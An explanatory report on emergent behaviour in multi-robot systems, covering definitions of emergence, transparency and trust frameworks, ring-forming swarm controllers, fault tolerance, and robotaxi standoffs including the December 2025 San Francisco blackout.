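# Emergent behaviour in multi-robot systems and why it is hard to predict, monitor, explain and trust

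## What emergence, transparency and trust mean for a group of robots

A multi-robot system is two or more robots that share a space or a task and whose actions affect one another. Examples include warehouse fleets, drone formations and the robotaxis in a single city. Because the robots react to one another and to their surroundings, the group can do things that nobody programmed into any single robot and that its designers and operators did not expect. Engineers call this emergent behaviour. It can be useful, but it can also cause problems such as blocked roads. In either case, the people responsible for the robots have to work out what the group is doing, explain it when asked, and decide how much to rely on the group.

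Six small wheeled robots, set down at random on a laboratory floor and switched on, might swerve about for a minute or two and then all drive round a single ring, evenly spaced and at the same speed. Each robot has only a controller, which is the rule or trained policy that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Here the rule is to turn one way when another robot is in view and the other way when none is. The ring is a group behaviour, meaning a pattern visible only across several robots. It is also emergent, because it arises from the robots' interactions and no single controller contains an instruction to form a ring.

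Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, use a ring of six robots as their running example and show how to define precisely when robots form a ring. They start with the robots' positions over time, which an observer can measure, and compute "information markers", which are numbers that summarise the group based on many robots' movements. One marker is average speed. Another, which they call circliness, is the difference between the farthest and nearest robots' distances from the group's centre, divided by the nearest robot's distance. A perfect ring scores zero. They describe the group as "milling", or circling in this way, when its average speed is above zero and its circliness is zero. In an invented example, a ring whose farthest robot is 52 centimetres from the centre and whose nearest is 50 scores 0.04, so with real robots someone has to choose how close to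 zero is close enough.

The same six robots also meet the definition of a second behaviour, diffusion, because they are evenly spaced. Behaviours can also appear and disappear over time. In a simulated run from random starting positions, milling appeared only after about 100 seconds. An observer can identify these behaviours without knowing the robots' latent states, which are internal properties, such as memory or a goal, that cannot be seen from outside. This makes the behaviours easier to measure, but it also means that the movements alone do not reveal what causes them.

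### Teams, swarms and strangers

Robot groups differ in who decides where each robot goes. In a centrally planned team, one computer or person works out the movements and the robots carry them out, as in a drone light show. A robot swarm has no leader, and each robot acts only on local information, as the six robots do. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms that work with human operators in disasters, similarly describes their coordination as decentralised, with each unit following fairly simple local rules.

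People use the word "swarm" inconsistently. Vega and Nowzari observe that engineers tend to call a drone show a swarm because hundreds of drones draw a bird, while biologists refuse to because of how the bird was formed. Like the biologists, they exclude drone shows from their own definition, since the drones make no decisions of their own. Their checklist is also stricter than most usage in excluding groups of dissimilar robots and robots that form a ring already encoded in their controllers. For most practical purposes, the looser test of having no leader and using only local information is enough.

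Robots with different owners can also form a multi-robot system when they share a space. Two delivery companies whose robots use the same pavement have no common plan and perhaps no means of communication, but their robots still get in each other's way. Emergent behaviour can therefore arise even though nobody designed the group, and neither company has the full record of what happened.

### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

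Roboticists took the word "emergence" from philosophy, where its meaning has long been disputed. The most useful classification for this report comes from the philosopher Bedau, whose *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* distinguishes nominal, weak and strong emergence.

A property is nominally emergent when a whole can have it but its parts cannot. Being a circle qualifies, because a single point has no shape but a collection of points can form a circle. This definition includes properties that are easy to derive from facts about the parts, which Bedau calls merely "resultant". For example, anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can conclude at once that they form a circle.

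Weak emergence adds the condition that someone with complete facts about the parts could derive the property, but only by simulation, that is, by stepping through the interactions one after another. Bedau's best example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows rapidly and throws off debris, and the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run the rule. After 1,103 steps the pattern settles into stable remains that fit inside a region of 51 by 109 cells. Under another rule, which Bedau calls Spreading Life, no cell ever dies and a dead cell comes alive if it has a living neighbour. Anybody can see without a simulation that living cells will keep spreading, so nothing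 about Spreading Life is weakly emergent.

The robots' ring has some of both. It follows from geometry that six robots at equal distances from a centre form a circle, but the usual way to find out whether these six will drive themselves into one from these starting positions is to run them.

A strongly emergent whole would have causal powers of its own that no amount of information about its parts could explain. Philosophers discuss strong emergence mostly in connection with consciousness. Bedau finds no evidence that it plays any role in contemporary science, and nothing about robot groups needs it as an explanation.

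Vega and Nowzari keep Bedau's labels but define them by feedback. They call emergence nominal when no robot's movement depends on any other robot, as with drones on preset paths, and weak when the robots' movements do depend on one another. They call it strong only when objects and behaviours in the system appear and disappear over time. They add that an observer's choice of label depends on what the observer knows about the robots' internal workings. The two schemes mostly agree, but they differ on some cases, such as Spreading Life. Every cell in Spreading Life responds to its neighbours, which is enough for weak emergence by the feedback test, but Bedau does not call it weakly emergent because the outcome is obvious. The feedback test is easier to apply to a robot whose software is open to inspection, but Bedau's test is a better guide to how hard prediction will be.

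Most cases in robotics are weak emergence on either account. The controllers, the hardware, the floor and any accidents along the way fully determine what the group does, but people usually have to run the system to find out the result. Bedau's strict definition requires that no short cut exists, even an undiscovered one. If a mathematician found a formula that gave the final ring directly from the starting positions, the ring would never have been weakly emergent in this strict sense. Bedau also allows for a milder grade, in which a short cut exists in principle but people must simulate in practice, and a lot of robotics probably belongs there.

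Weakly emergent behaviour can also be forecast fairly confidently. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which every starting pattern quickly collapses into a few small stable or blinking remnants. An observer can learn this general law by watching many runs, but must run a particular starting pattern to find out exactly which remnants it will leave.

### Emergence as surprise

A rival view locates emergence in the observer. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) apply a three-condition test for emergence that they had devised with a colleague two years earlier. First, the designer describes the system in a language of local interactions between components. Second, an observer who fully knows the design describes the running system in a different language, that of global behaviour. Third, the causal link between the local interactions and the global behaviour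 is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

Ronald and Sipper illustrate this with two imaginary office robots. A mail cart follows a painted line, and the engineer who lays the line knows where the cart will go. A rubbish-collecting robot gets its controller from simulated evolution, a process that breeds programs and selects them by their results. In the story, the second robot clears 72% of the litter it finds, which the client considers a success, but its designer still cannot fully explain how its sensors and motors achieve this. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise", because the designer expects the robot to work but remains puzzled that it does.

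Bedau sets this approach aside as subjective, which is a reasonable objection, since the same ring would be emergent for a new student but not for a professor who has seen it fifty times. Ronald and Sipper more or less accept this, writing that emergence subsides as engineers gain experience with a process. But their test captures something the other definitions leave out, which is the gap between the terms people use to build a system and the terms they use to describe what they see it do. Operators have to deal with that gap. Ronald and Sipper also sensibly recommend a strict review of how a product was tested if it contains any technology that passes their test for emergence. It seems best to keep both ideas, but to distinguish whether a behaviour arises from interactions between the robots from whether it surprises the people watching them.

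Neither view implies that emergent behaviour is inexplicable. Weakly emergent behaviour can by definition be derived, though only at length, and an investigator with a complete record could follow the R pentomino from its first step to its last. Emergent behaviour is also not inherently harmful. Ronald and Sipper accept that it may be helpful or a nuisance, and one of their examples is the unexpectedly good resistance to noise that made neural networks commercially useful for reading printed characters. Many swarm engineers choose local rules specifically to produce emergence. A ring of robots is a success in a laboratory that set out to produce one but an obstruction across a hospital entrance, even if the robots' controllers are identical in both cases.

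### Transparency and its parts

If a group's behaviour is not written down anywhere, the people around it have to rely on whatever information they can get. Transparency is how far people can get the information they need to understand and anticipate a system. Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, complain that researchers use the term widely but define it badly and confuse it with related concepts. To fix this, they treat transparency as the overarching concept and place interpretability, explainability and predictability under it.

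Interpretability is how far a person can follow a system's inner workings. Explainability is how far the system can give a person usable reasons for what it did. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* and note that interpretability requires more detail. Predictability is how far a person can anticipate what the system will do. Mazzola and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for movement that matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. They pair it with legibility, meaning movement that lets the observer work out the goal. Longo, for one, lists transparency, traceability and explainability side by side rather than in a hierarchy.

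The six robots show why the parts need separate names. Their controller, which uses one sensor reading to choose between two turns, is about as interpretable as software gets. Yet most people who read it could not say why the robots form a ring, and a log of every robot's turns would not help them much. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, a study of what people need explained about swarms, notes that explaining a swarm means explaining its collective behaviour, which need not be the sum of what the individual robots do.

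What should an operator's screen show, then? A widely used answer is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. It sorts the information into three levels:

- Level 1 covers the current state: what the agent is doing, its goals and the actions it proposes.
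- Level 2 covers the reasons: the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent took into account.
- Level 3 covers the projected outcome: what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

The model takes its structure from an older theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive, then comprehend, then project. Chen and colleagues drop the older theory's requirement that each step build on the one before. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, and can leave the reasons for later. More information also gives the operator more to read.

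### Trust and reliance

The aim of transparency is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to make people trust robots more. If a system is unreliable and its screen makes that clear, the operator should trust it less. The situation matters because a fleet that copes well in an open yard may do badly at a narrow door, so one general level of trust would be wrong in at least one of the two places. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) likewise treats trust and transparency as connected but distinct, and warns that a change to a system can strengthen one facet of trust while weakening another.

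Reliance is what a person does with the system's output, such as accepting or overriding it, as distinct from how the person feels about the system. In *Trust in Automation*, the standard review of the subject, Lee and See (2004) describe two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is depending on automation inappropriately, and disuse is rejecting capabilities it really has. They also point out that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, an operator may let a fleet plan its own routes but still check every tenth one.

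Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when complexity and unexpected situations make a full understanding impractical. An operator can check how a simple machine works, but an operator with sixty interacting robots and a few seconds to decide falls back on trust. It then matters a great deal that this trust is well calibrated. Past performance is the obvious basis for calibrating it, but a good record for each robot on its own does not establish a good record for the group.

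### Three questions for a group

Anyone in charge of a single robot wants to know what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. These three questions roughly match the levels of Chen and colleagues' model, and each is harder to answer when there are many robots.

A robot can report its own position and task, but no robot in a swarm holds the state of the whole group. To show an operator what the swarm is doing, somebody has to choose which robots to count, which markers to compute and where to set the cut-offs, and the operator sees the result of those choices. Longo makes this point about drone swarms in disasters, where software filters, merges, scores and ranks what the drones sense before a picture reaches the operator.

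Level 2 of the model covers why a system is doing what it is doing. For a centrally planned team, the planner's goals and constraints can answer that well enough. The six robots have no planner, and although each can report why it turned left, none of them has a reason for the ring. That explanation has to come from someone outside the group who has studied how the turns add up.

With weak emergence, the only way to find out what the robots will do next may be to run the system or a good simulation of it. Watching for longer helps less than one might hope. In Vega and Nowzari's simulated run, an observer who stopped watching after 90 seconds would not have seen a ring.

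## How simple interactions produce behaviour that no robot was given

The six robots that drive themselves into a ring have a controller short enough to work through in full. Each robot moves forward at a constant speed v and can change only the direction in which it turns. If x and y give its position and θ its heading, it moves like this:

dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = u

The robot's single sensor covers a cone in front of it, with range γ and opening angle φ. The sensor's output h is 1 if at least one other robot is inside the cone and 0 if none is. It does not reveal how many robots are there, how far away they are or where they are heading. The controller uses this one bit to pick the turning rate u:

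u = +ω (turn left) if h = 1

u = −ω (turn right) if h = 0

That is the whole program. It has no memory, no map and no messages between robots.

### How the ring forms

A robot with no other robot in view keeps turning right, so it drives clockwise round a small circle of radius v/ω. At a speed v of 0.25 metres per second and a turning rate ω of 45 degrees per second, the radius is about 32 centimetres.

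Now a second robot drives ahead of the first on a larger clockwise ring. Because the ring curves to the right, the robot ahead sits slightly to the right of the follower's heading. As the follower turns right, the robot ahead enters its cone, and the follower switches to a left turn. The left turn swings the cone off the robot ahead, and the follower turns right again. The two turns alternate rapidly and average out to a right-hand curve gentler than the one the follower would drive alone. If every robot follows the one in front in this way, the chain can close into a ring.

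Robots that start at random positions need time before a collective behaviour emerges. At first they detect one another, swerve and lose track of one another again, as in roughly the first 100 seconds of Vega and Nowzari's simulated run.

The geometry of the finished ring is simple enough to calculate, as Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect Swarm Control*, did. In an evenly spaced ring of N robots, the robot ahead lies 180°/N to the right of the follower's heading. It sits exactly on the edge of the cone if half the cone's angle equals that amount, which gives φ = 360°/N. If it also sits at the limit of the sensor's range, trigonometry gives the radius of the ring:

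R = γ / (2 sin(180°/N))

For six robots with a range of one metre, the cone has to be 60 degrees wide and the ring has a radius of one metre. Each robot's turning radius, v/ω, must also be no larger than R, because a robot that turns in a wider circle than the ring cannot follow it. At 0.25 metres per second, a robot must therefore be able to turn at about 14 degrees per second or faster.

The proof shows that a ring with these properties will persist if nothing disturbs it, but not that the robots will form the ring from any starting position. In simulation they often did, but when the turning circle was nearly as large as the ring, a few groups eventually fell apart into disorganised motion. Rings can also form with combinations of settings that do not meet the proof's conditions.

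### Same rule, different outcomes

In simulation, Vega and colleagues varied only the field of view and the number of robots, and found that rings appeared only in a thin band of combinations, with narrower fields of view needing more robots. They then tested groups of four to eleven small wheeled robots called Flockbots, each with a field of view of only 12 degrees. As the simulation had predicted, well-shaped rings needed nine robots. The simulation also predicted that the ring would keep growing as robots joined and would break into smaller groups at 31, but the team did not have enough robots to test this.

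Outside the band, the same controller produces different behaviour. The 2023 simulations had six outcomes: a stable ring, a pulsating ring, a lopsided oval, disorganised motion, a ring that kept collapsing and re-forming, and a group that split up. The boundaries between these outcomes depend partly on the thresholds researchers choose. In 2023 the team counted a group as a ring if its circliness, which measures how far the group departs from a perfect circle, was below 0.3. Two years later they required a value below 0.01.

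The later work, *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (Vega, Mattson and colleagues, 2025), also shows how little margin for error there can be on real hardware. The robots were about 19 centimetres long, and each had a camera that detected green balls on top of the others. Six robots with a 50-degree field of view and the speeds used above formed a ring, as the simulation predicted. The simulation also predicted a stable ring for seven, but the seven real robots formed a circle that gradually broke apart. The geometry may explain why. Dividing 360 degrees by 50 gives a critical value of 7.2, so seven is the largest whole number of robots below it, and small errors in sensing or steering could push the group past that value.

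Changing how each robot responds to its one bit changes the group's behaviour. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, a 2024 study of how to transfer swarm behaviours to real robots, compares the ring controller with one that makes a robot reverse when it sees another and turn on the spot when it doesn't. This rule spreads the robots out evenly. Vega and colleagues ran it on eight real robots, and it worked in every trial. In simulation it also worked at every speed and turning rate they tried, although the number of robots and the field of view still mattered. Two equally simple controllers can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they produce the intended behaviour.

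### Feedback between neighbours

The ring depends on negative feedback, in which a change sets off a response that counteracts it. When a robot turns too far right, its neighbour comes into view, which makes the robot turn left. Positive feedback amplifies a change. For example, if robots move towards their neighbours, a clump that forms by chance can draw in more robots.

Whether robots move towards or away from their neighbours can determine which pattern the group forms. The Wyss Institute's *robotic swarm swims like a school of fish* describes underwater robots, called Bluebots, that detect one another's lights with cameras. To gather, each robot locates its neighbours and moves towards their centre; to disperse, it moves away from it. To swim in a circle, each robot follows the lights directly in front of it in a clockwise direction. The researchers used dispersal in a simple search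 for a red light in the tank.

Many groups combine several responses, and the balance between them determines the outcome. *Visual collective behaviors on spherical robots*, a 2024 experiment with ten rolling robots, varied the strength of two responses: attraction, which pulls robots together, and alignment, which turns each robot to match its neighbours' direction. Alignment can produce positive feedback, because each robot that adopts a direction makes the others more likely to adopt it. The robots circled at most levels of attraction when alignment was above 0.15 on the experiment's scale, but mostly stayed in a state the experimenters call swarming when alignment was below 0.06 or attraction was above 0.17. At one setting with strong attraction and strong alignment, the group was bistable, meaning that it could settle into either of two patterns, so nobody could predict from the settings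 alone which one it would adopt.

### Changing what other robots respond to

Robots can also influence one another indirectly, by changing something in the environment that others respond to. Biologists call this stigmergy, and the usual example is an ant trail. An ant that finds food leaves a scent, other ants follow the scent and add their own, and the trail grows stronger without any of them having to meet the first ant.

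Robots can leave trails as data instead of scent. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated trail-guided foraging and two other tasks, then checked all three on e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots. They describe foraging as a sequence in which robots scatter to explore, find a resource, gather, return home, form a trail and explore again. The controller steers each robot by combining the trail with other influences.

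In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield had ten e-puck robots travel together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot's beacon sensor was either on or off, so no robot could tell by itself which direction the beacon was in. But the robots at the front blocked the light from those behind, and Bjerknes and Winfield programmed lit robots to start avoiding their neighbours at a slightly greater distance than robots in shadow did. The front robots therefore tended to move away from those behind them. The robots behind followed because every robot also turned back towards the group when it had gone too long without a close encounter. Together, these reactions moved the group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres per minute.

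This is a clear example of useful emergence, because the group can do something that none of its members can do alone. The experimenters found that the movement needed at least five robots.

The shadows are a limited case of stigmergy, since they move with the robots and leave nothing behind. A lasting trail can keep attracting robots after the reason for it has gone, and an investigator who looks only at the robots' positions will miss the cause of their behaviour.

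### Crowding and contact

Robots also interact simply by taking up space. In Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm, the group's speed falls with the square root of the number of robots, although nobody programmed the robots to slow down in large groups. A group of 40 should travel about half as fast as a group of ten.

Crowding can also bring a group to a stop. When the experimenters set attraction and avoidance very low in the ten rolling robots, avoidance was too weak to keep them apart, and they bunched together without moving. Strong alignment partly fixed this, but the real group stayed more compact than the simulated one.

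Robots collide when avoidance fails. The rolling robots responded to one another with a time delay, and some collided before the group became organised. Collisions can also change the final pattern. In simulations by Vega and colleagues, one outcome of the ring controller was a clump that formed because the robots ran into each other. A collision moves a robot in a way its controller did not command, and Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) point out in *Bugs with Features* that a robot relying on vision may be unable to measure how far a bump or a slipping wheel has moved it. Its estimates of its neighbours' motion can then be wrong too.

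Some tasks depend on physical contact. Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, cite an experiment in which 200 microscopic robots, driven by laser light, learned to transport cargo together. When several robots push the same load, each push changes how the load moves for the others, so the robots affect one another even if they exchange no signals.

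### How one half-broken robot can hold back the group

Bjerknes and Winfield found that a robot that has partly failed can do more harm than one that has failed completely. They deliberately caused failures in their ten e-pucks to test whether swarms are robust, as engineers often expect them to be because they contain many interchangeable robots.

To stay together, each robot flashes an infrared signal, and its neighbours use these signals to estimate the centre of the group. A robot that loses all power stops flashing, and the others treat it as an obstacle and drive round it. If only its motors fail, it keeps flashing, so its neighbours still treat it as part of the group and keep turning back towards it. The group gets away only when its drift towards the beacon overcomes this pull.

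The experimenters measured how long the rest of the group took to get clear, with ten runs for each case:

| Failure in a group of ten | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with no delay from the failure | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds, but the group reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

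The times varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 417 seconds for a single motor failure, so the averages are rough, but the difference between a dead robot and an anchoring one is still large. Even when the group escaped, it sometimes left healthy robots behind. In one run, a working robot kept orbiting the broken one.

Anchoring might worry someone planning a large swarm because adding robots makes it more likely that at least one will fail in this way. Suppose, for illustration, that each robot has a 5% chance of such a failure during a job, that the failures are independent, and that one failure is enough to stop the group. The chance of at least one failure among N robots is then 1 − 0.95^N, which is 40% for 10 robots and 92% for 50.

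The group of ten did better in the real experiments, where one anchoring robot delayed it but never stopped it, and two stopped it in four runs out of ten. If stopping the group takes at least two failures, the risk falls from 40% to about 9%, and the group would still get away in many of those cases. The experimenters caused the failures themselves, and caused both at once when there were two, so their trials show how much damage such failures do but not how often they happen.

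Each robot's risk of failing rises with the size of the swarm, because a larger swarm is wider and slower and takes longer to leave a broken robot behind. Bjerknes and Winfield estimate that this takes about 88 seconds for every robot in the swarm, and more robots can fail in the meantime. They also estimate that a swarm can cope as long as at least 90% of its robots are working. If that held at every size and the risk per robot stayed at 5%, a swarm of 50 would be safer than a swarm of ten, with about a 4% risk of being unable to cope instead of 9%.

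They put this into a standard reliability formula, in which k is the number of robots that must keep working and p is the chance that any one robot survives for a time t:

P = Σ (from i = k to N) of C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i), with p = e^(−t/MTBF)

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N, and MTBF is the average time before a robot fails. The calculation uses an MTBF of eight hours, based on other researchers' records of 13 robots. A swarm of 40 needs almost an hour to get clear of a broken robot. Each robot has about an 11% chance of failing during that hour, so four or five fail on average, and the swarm can tolerate four. Its reliability is therefore about 0.5. If robots lasted 24 hours on average, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 would grow from 20 robots to 70.

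These figures are extrapolated from ten robots, and Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the 90% threshold may not hold for larger swarms. The finding that adding robots does not automatically make a swarm more robust is more dependable.

Anchoring does not affect every swarm equally. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, a 2015 study of robots on open water, reports frequent motor faults that made robots stop or drive in circles. Although the controllers had been developed without such faults, the faults did not compromise the swarm's overall performance. These stoppages were temporary, whereas the broken e-pucks never moved again. The study did not inject faults systematically, so it does not show how much permanent failure the swarm would have tolerated.

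### Getting free of a broken robot

*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) describes shutting a faulty robot down completely, or having the others abandon it, as a feasible solution to anchoring. However, someone or something has to notice the fault first, and each removal leaves fewer working robots, which becomes a problem on long jobs that need a minimum number.

A robot that relies on vision struggles to tell which of its neighbours are moving, because its own movement makes everything around it appear to move. Shefi and colleagues based their solution on locusts, which alternate between marching and pausing. In their simulation, each robot pauses from time to time to watch its neighbours. A neighbour that stays still throughout the pause is probably broken, and the robot can ignore it unless the two get too close.

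The remedy created a new group behaviour. Two healthy robots that paused at the same time could each classify the other as broken, and when robots consistently avoided the neighbours they suspected, the swarm split into groups heading in different directions. The researchers reduced this problem by having each robot treat a suspect as broken only half the time, at random. With 8 of 40 robots stuck, the original controller could not get the healthy ones to move in a common direction, but the modified one could. However, the modified controller made the swarm slower when few robots were broken. These results come from simulations with simplified vision, so a test on real robots could reveal further problems.

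### Who or what writes the controller

The ring controller is short enough to write by hand. The designer specifies how each robot responds to its sensor, and the ring arises from the robots' interactions. However, a person does not always think of the rule first. Vega and colleagues note that earlier researchers found circling with a search program that tried out controllers and looked for new kinds of group behaviour.

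A designer can also specify the desired group behaviour and let a computer search for a controller that produces it. *Spiking Neural Networks as a Controller for Emergent Swarm Agents*, a 2024 study of a brain-inspired type of neural network, scored controllers on how close the robots came to a perfect circle and how long they kept it up. The search found individual responses that produced this behaviour. Each robot still received only one bit at a time, although its network could also use earlier readings.

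Multi-agent reinforcement learning gives the designer a third option. Several simulated robots act by trial and error, and a training program adjusts their controllers, called policies, to earn more reward. The reward need not depend on group behaviour. Mi and colleagues trained simulated predators and prey this way. A predator gained a point for touching a prey, and the prey lost one. Although the prey got no reward for staying together, they moved in herds when predators were present and in aligned flocks without them. In a walled arena, they swirled together.

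The group behaviour arose from the reward, the sensors, the penalties and the arena together. The designers let each prey sense the positions and headings of its six nearest fellow prey, and they added small penalties for using energy and touching the walls. The energy penalty was ten times as heavy for turning as for accelerating, which may have encouraged steady, parallel movement. The researchers had to analyse the policy after training to find out why the prey gathered where they did.

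In their other task, the designers specified more of the outcome, including most of the final arrangement. Simulated robots had to fill a shape such as a star, and each earned a reward only when it was inside the shape, had avoided collisions and was well placed relative to its neighbours and the remaining gaps. The robots learned how to reach that arrangement. The empty centre attracted them first, and the edges became more attractive as the centre filled up.

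Hand-written and learned parts can also work together. In Jin and colleagues' foraging system, people defined influences such as attraction to a target, avoidance of obstacles and movement away from crowded areas. A neural network learned how strongly to apply each one and when a robot should change role, within fixed limits. This gives engineers more to inspect than a network that issues motor commands directly. But the seven robots that lost their ring show that limits on each robot's settings do not by themselves guarantee a good result for the group.

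Language models can also control robots, by turning written instructions into commands or program code. The designer writes a prompt that gives the goal, the available actions and perhaps some rules of conduct. How much of the group's behaviour arises from interaction depends on how the model is used. If one model plans every robot's route, the behaviour may follow largely from that central plan. If a model writes a short controller before the robots start, that controller is much like a hand-written rule, and people can test it in the same way. If each robot consults a model while it moves, the robots' choices can affect one another in ways that the prompt does not cover.

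The last arrangement is probably the hardest to predict, although this is an inference from how such systems work, not an experimental result. A prompt such as "keep out of the other robots' way" leaves the model to decide what counts as being in the way, and its answer may vary with how the situation is worded. If every robot uses the same model, they may repeatedly all give way and then all set off again at the same time, which is a livelock. A large language model may also take longer to respond than a rule that reads one bit, and the rolling robots collided because of a delay in a simple avoidance rule.

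## Jams and standstills in working robot fleets

In late October 2026, three robotaxis met on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, and none of them could get past. They were a Tesla Cybercab and one car each from Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, shared a video by amused pedestrians and called it the first three-way showdown on film.

The fullest description of the cars' movements comes from a Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), which relays the video and remarks by the person who filmed it. Parked cars lined both sides of the street. A white Waymo came face to face with the box-shaped Zoox, and the Cybercab got stuck with them. The Waymo kept edging forward instead of giving way. The Cybercab repeatedly reversed to make room and then moved forward again, but the cars remained stuck. The item does not describe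 what the Zoox did or how the standoff ended.

Another Austin standoff, about a week later, had a better witness. Chase Dowling was riding in a Cybercab when a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with it. A second Waymo had come up behind, so the Cybercab could not reverse either. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces Dowling's account and photographs. They are good evidence of where the cars stood, but a passenger cannot see why each car's software kept it stopped. Neither standoff's account draws on vehicle logs, so any explanation of why the cars stayed stuck is partly a guess.

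### How careful cars get stuck

The cars boxed in around Dowling look like a deadlock, a standstill in which each robot waits for another to move. Computer scientists worked out the conditions for deadlock decades ago, for programs competing for memory and devices, and the conditions carry over easily to roads:

- Only one car can occupy a stretch of road at a time.
- Each car keeps the stretch it has while it waits for the next one.
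- Nobody can take a stretch of road away from the car that is on it.
- The waits form a loop, so that following them from car to car leads back to the start.

All four conditions must hold for a deadlock to occur, so removing any one prevents it. For example, a tow truck removes the third, and a driver who backs into a side street removes the second.

The Cybercab in the October video kept moving, which sounds more like livelock, in which robots keep responding to one another but make no progress. Suppose two cars meet and both reverse after five seconds. Each then detects a clear road, drives forward and meets the other again. Giving way is usually the right response to a blocked road, but it fails here because both cars reverse, and then advance, at the same time.

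A standard remedy is to have each car decide at random whether to go or wait. If the two cars choose independently and with equal probability, there is a one in two chance in each round that exactly one goes. The chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is 1/32, or about 3%. With three cars, the chance that exactly one goes is three in eight per round, and the chance of still being stuck after five rounds is about 10%. Real cars would also need room to back up whenever two went at once.

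A cautious rule that works for one car can therefore fail when several cars follow it. A car that waits to enter a gap until the other vehicle has clearly stopped or left will rarely hit anything, and among human drivers it will usually get through, because eventually someone waves it on or goes first. Two cars following this rule can wait for each other indefinitely. Herger suggests that developers trained robotaxis to cope with erratic human drivers, and that the cars are now meeting other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. This is plausible, but one short video and one passenger's account can't show how often it happens.

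Such meetings should become more common as fleets grow. If two companies each double the number of cars they run in the same streets, the number of possible pairings between their cars quadruples. The chance of a standoff may not rise as fast, since the companies can also improve their software, but a good record with small fleets is little evidence of how larger ones will interact.

### The San Francisco blackout

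Cars can also delay one another from opposite sides of a city. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars began stopping at junctions where the lights were out, and some stopped in the middle. A Mission District resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them.

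The cars' rule for dark traffic lights was to treat the junction as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes also send a request to a remote assistant, a staff member who can see what the car sees and give advice, to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions for a reply.

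The local news site The Voice SF reported Waymo's figures from a city hearing in March 2026. Just over 800 of its cars entered the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of about two per car. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars. At least 63 of the stops, or about 4%, ended only when somebody came to retrieve the car.

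Even a brief stop can do harm if the car is in the wrong place. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

### A queue that connects the cars

Each request took up a remote assistant's time and made every car behind it in the queue wait longer, so the cars could delay one another without communicating.

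Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a company has 600 cars on the road and its assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. Normally each car makes one request an hour, which is 10 a minute across the fleet. If the lights go out and requests rise to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes 200 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait another ten minutes for an answer.

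Two hundred is an upper estimate, because a car that is already waiting does not make new requests. If the cars still moving each ask every 15 minutes, the number waiting after t minutes is:

Q(t) = 300 (1 − e^(−t/15))

This gives about 146 cars after ten minutes. The number then levels off at 300, when half the fleet is stopped and the other half makes just enough requests to keep the assistants busy. Conditions on real streets could be worse than the formula predicts, since stopped cars add to congestion and may cause other cars to need help.

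The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fell back to 10 a minute when 200 cars were waiting, the assistants would need another 20 minutes to clear the queue.

Waymo's capacity for remote assistance is hard to work out from what the company has published. Waymo (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Together they can answer 140 requests a minute if each takes 30 seconds, but only about 23 if each takes three minutes. The normal demand is not public either. Senator Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none disclosed how often those staff step in.

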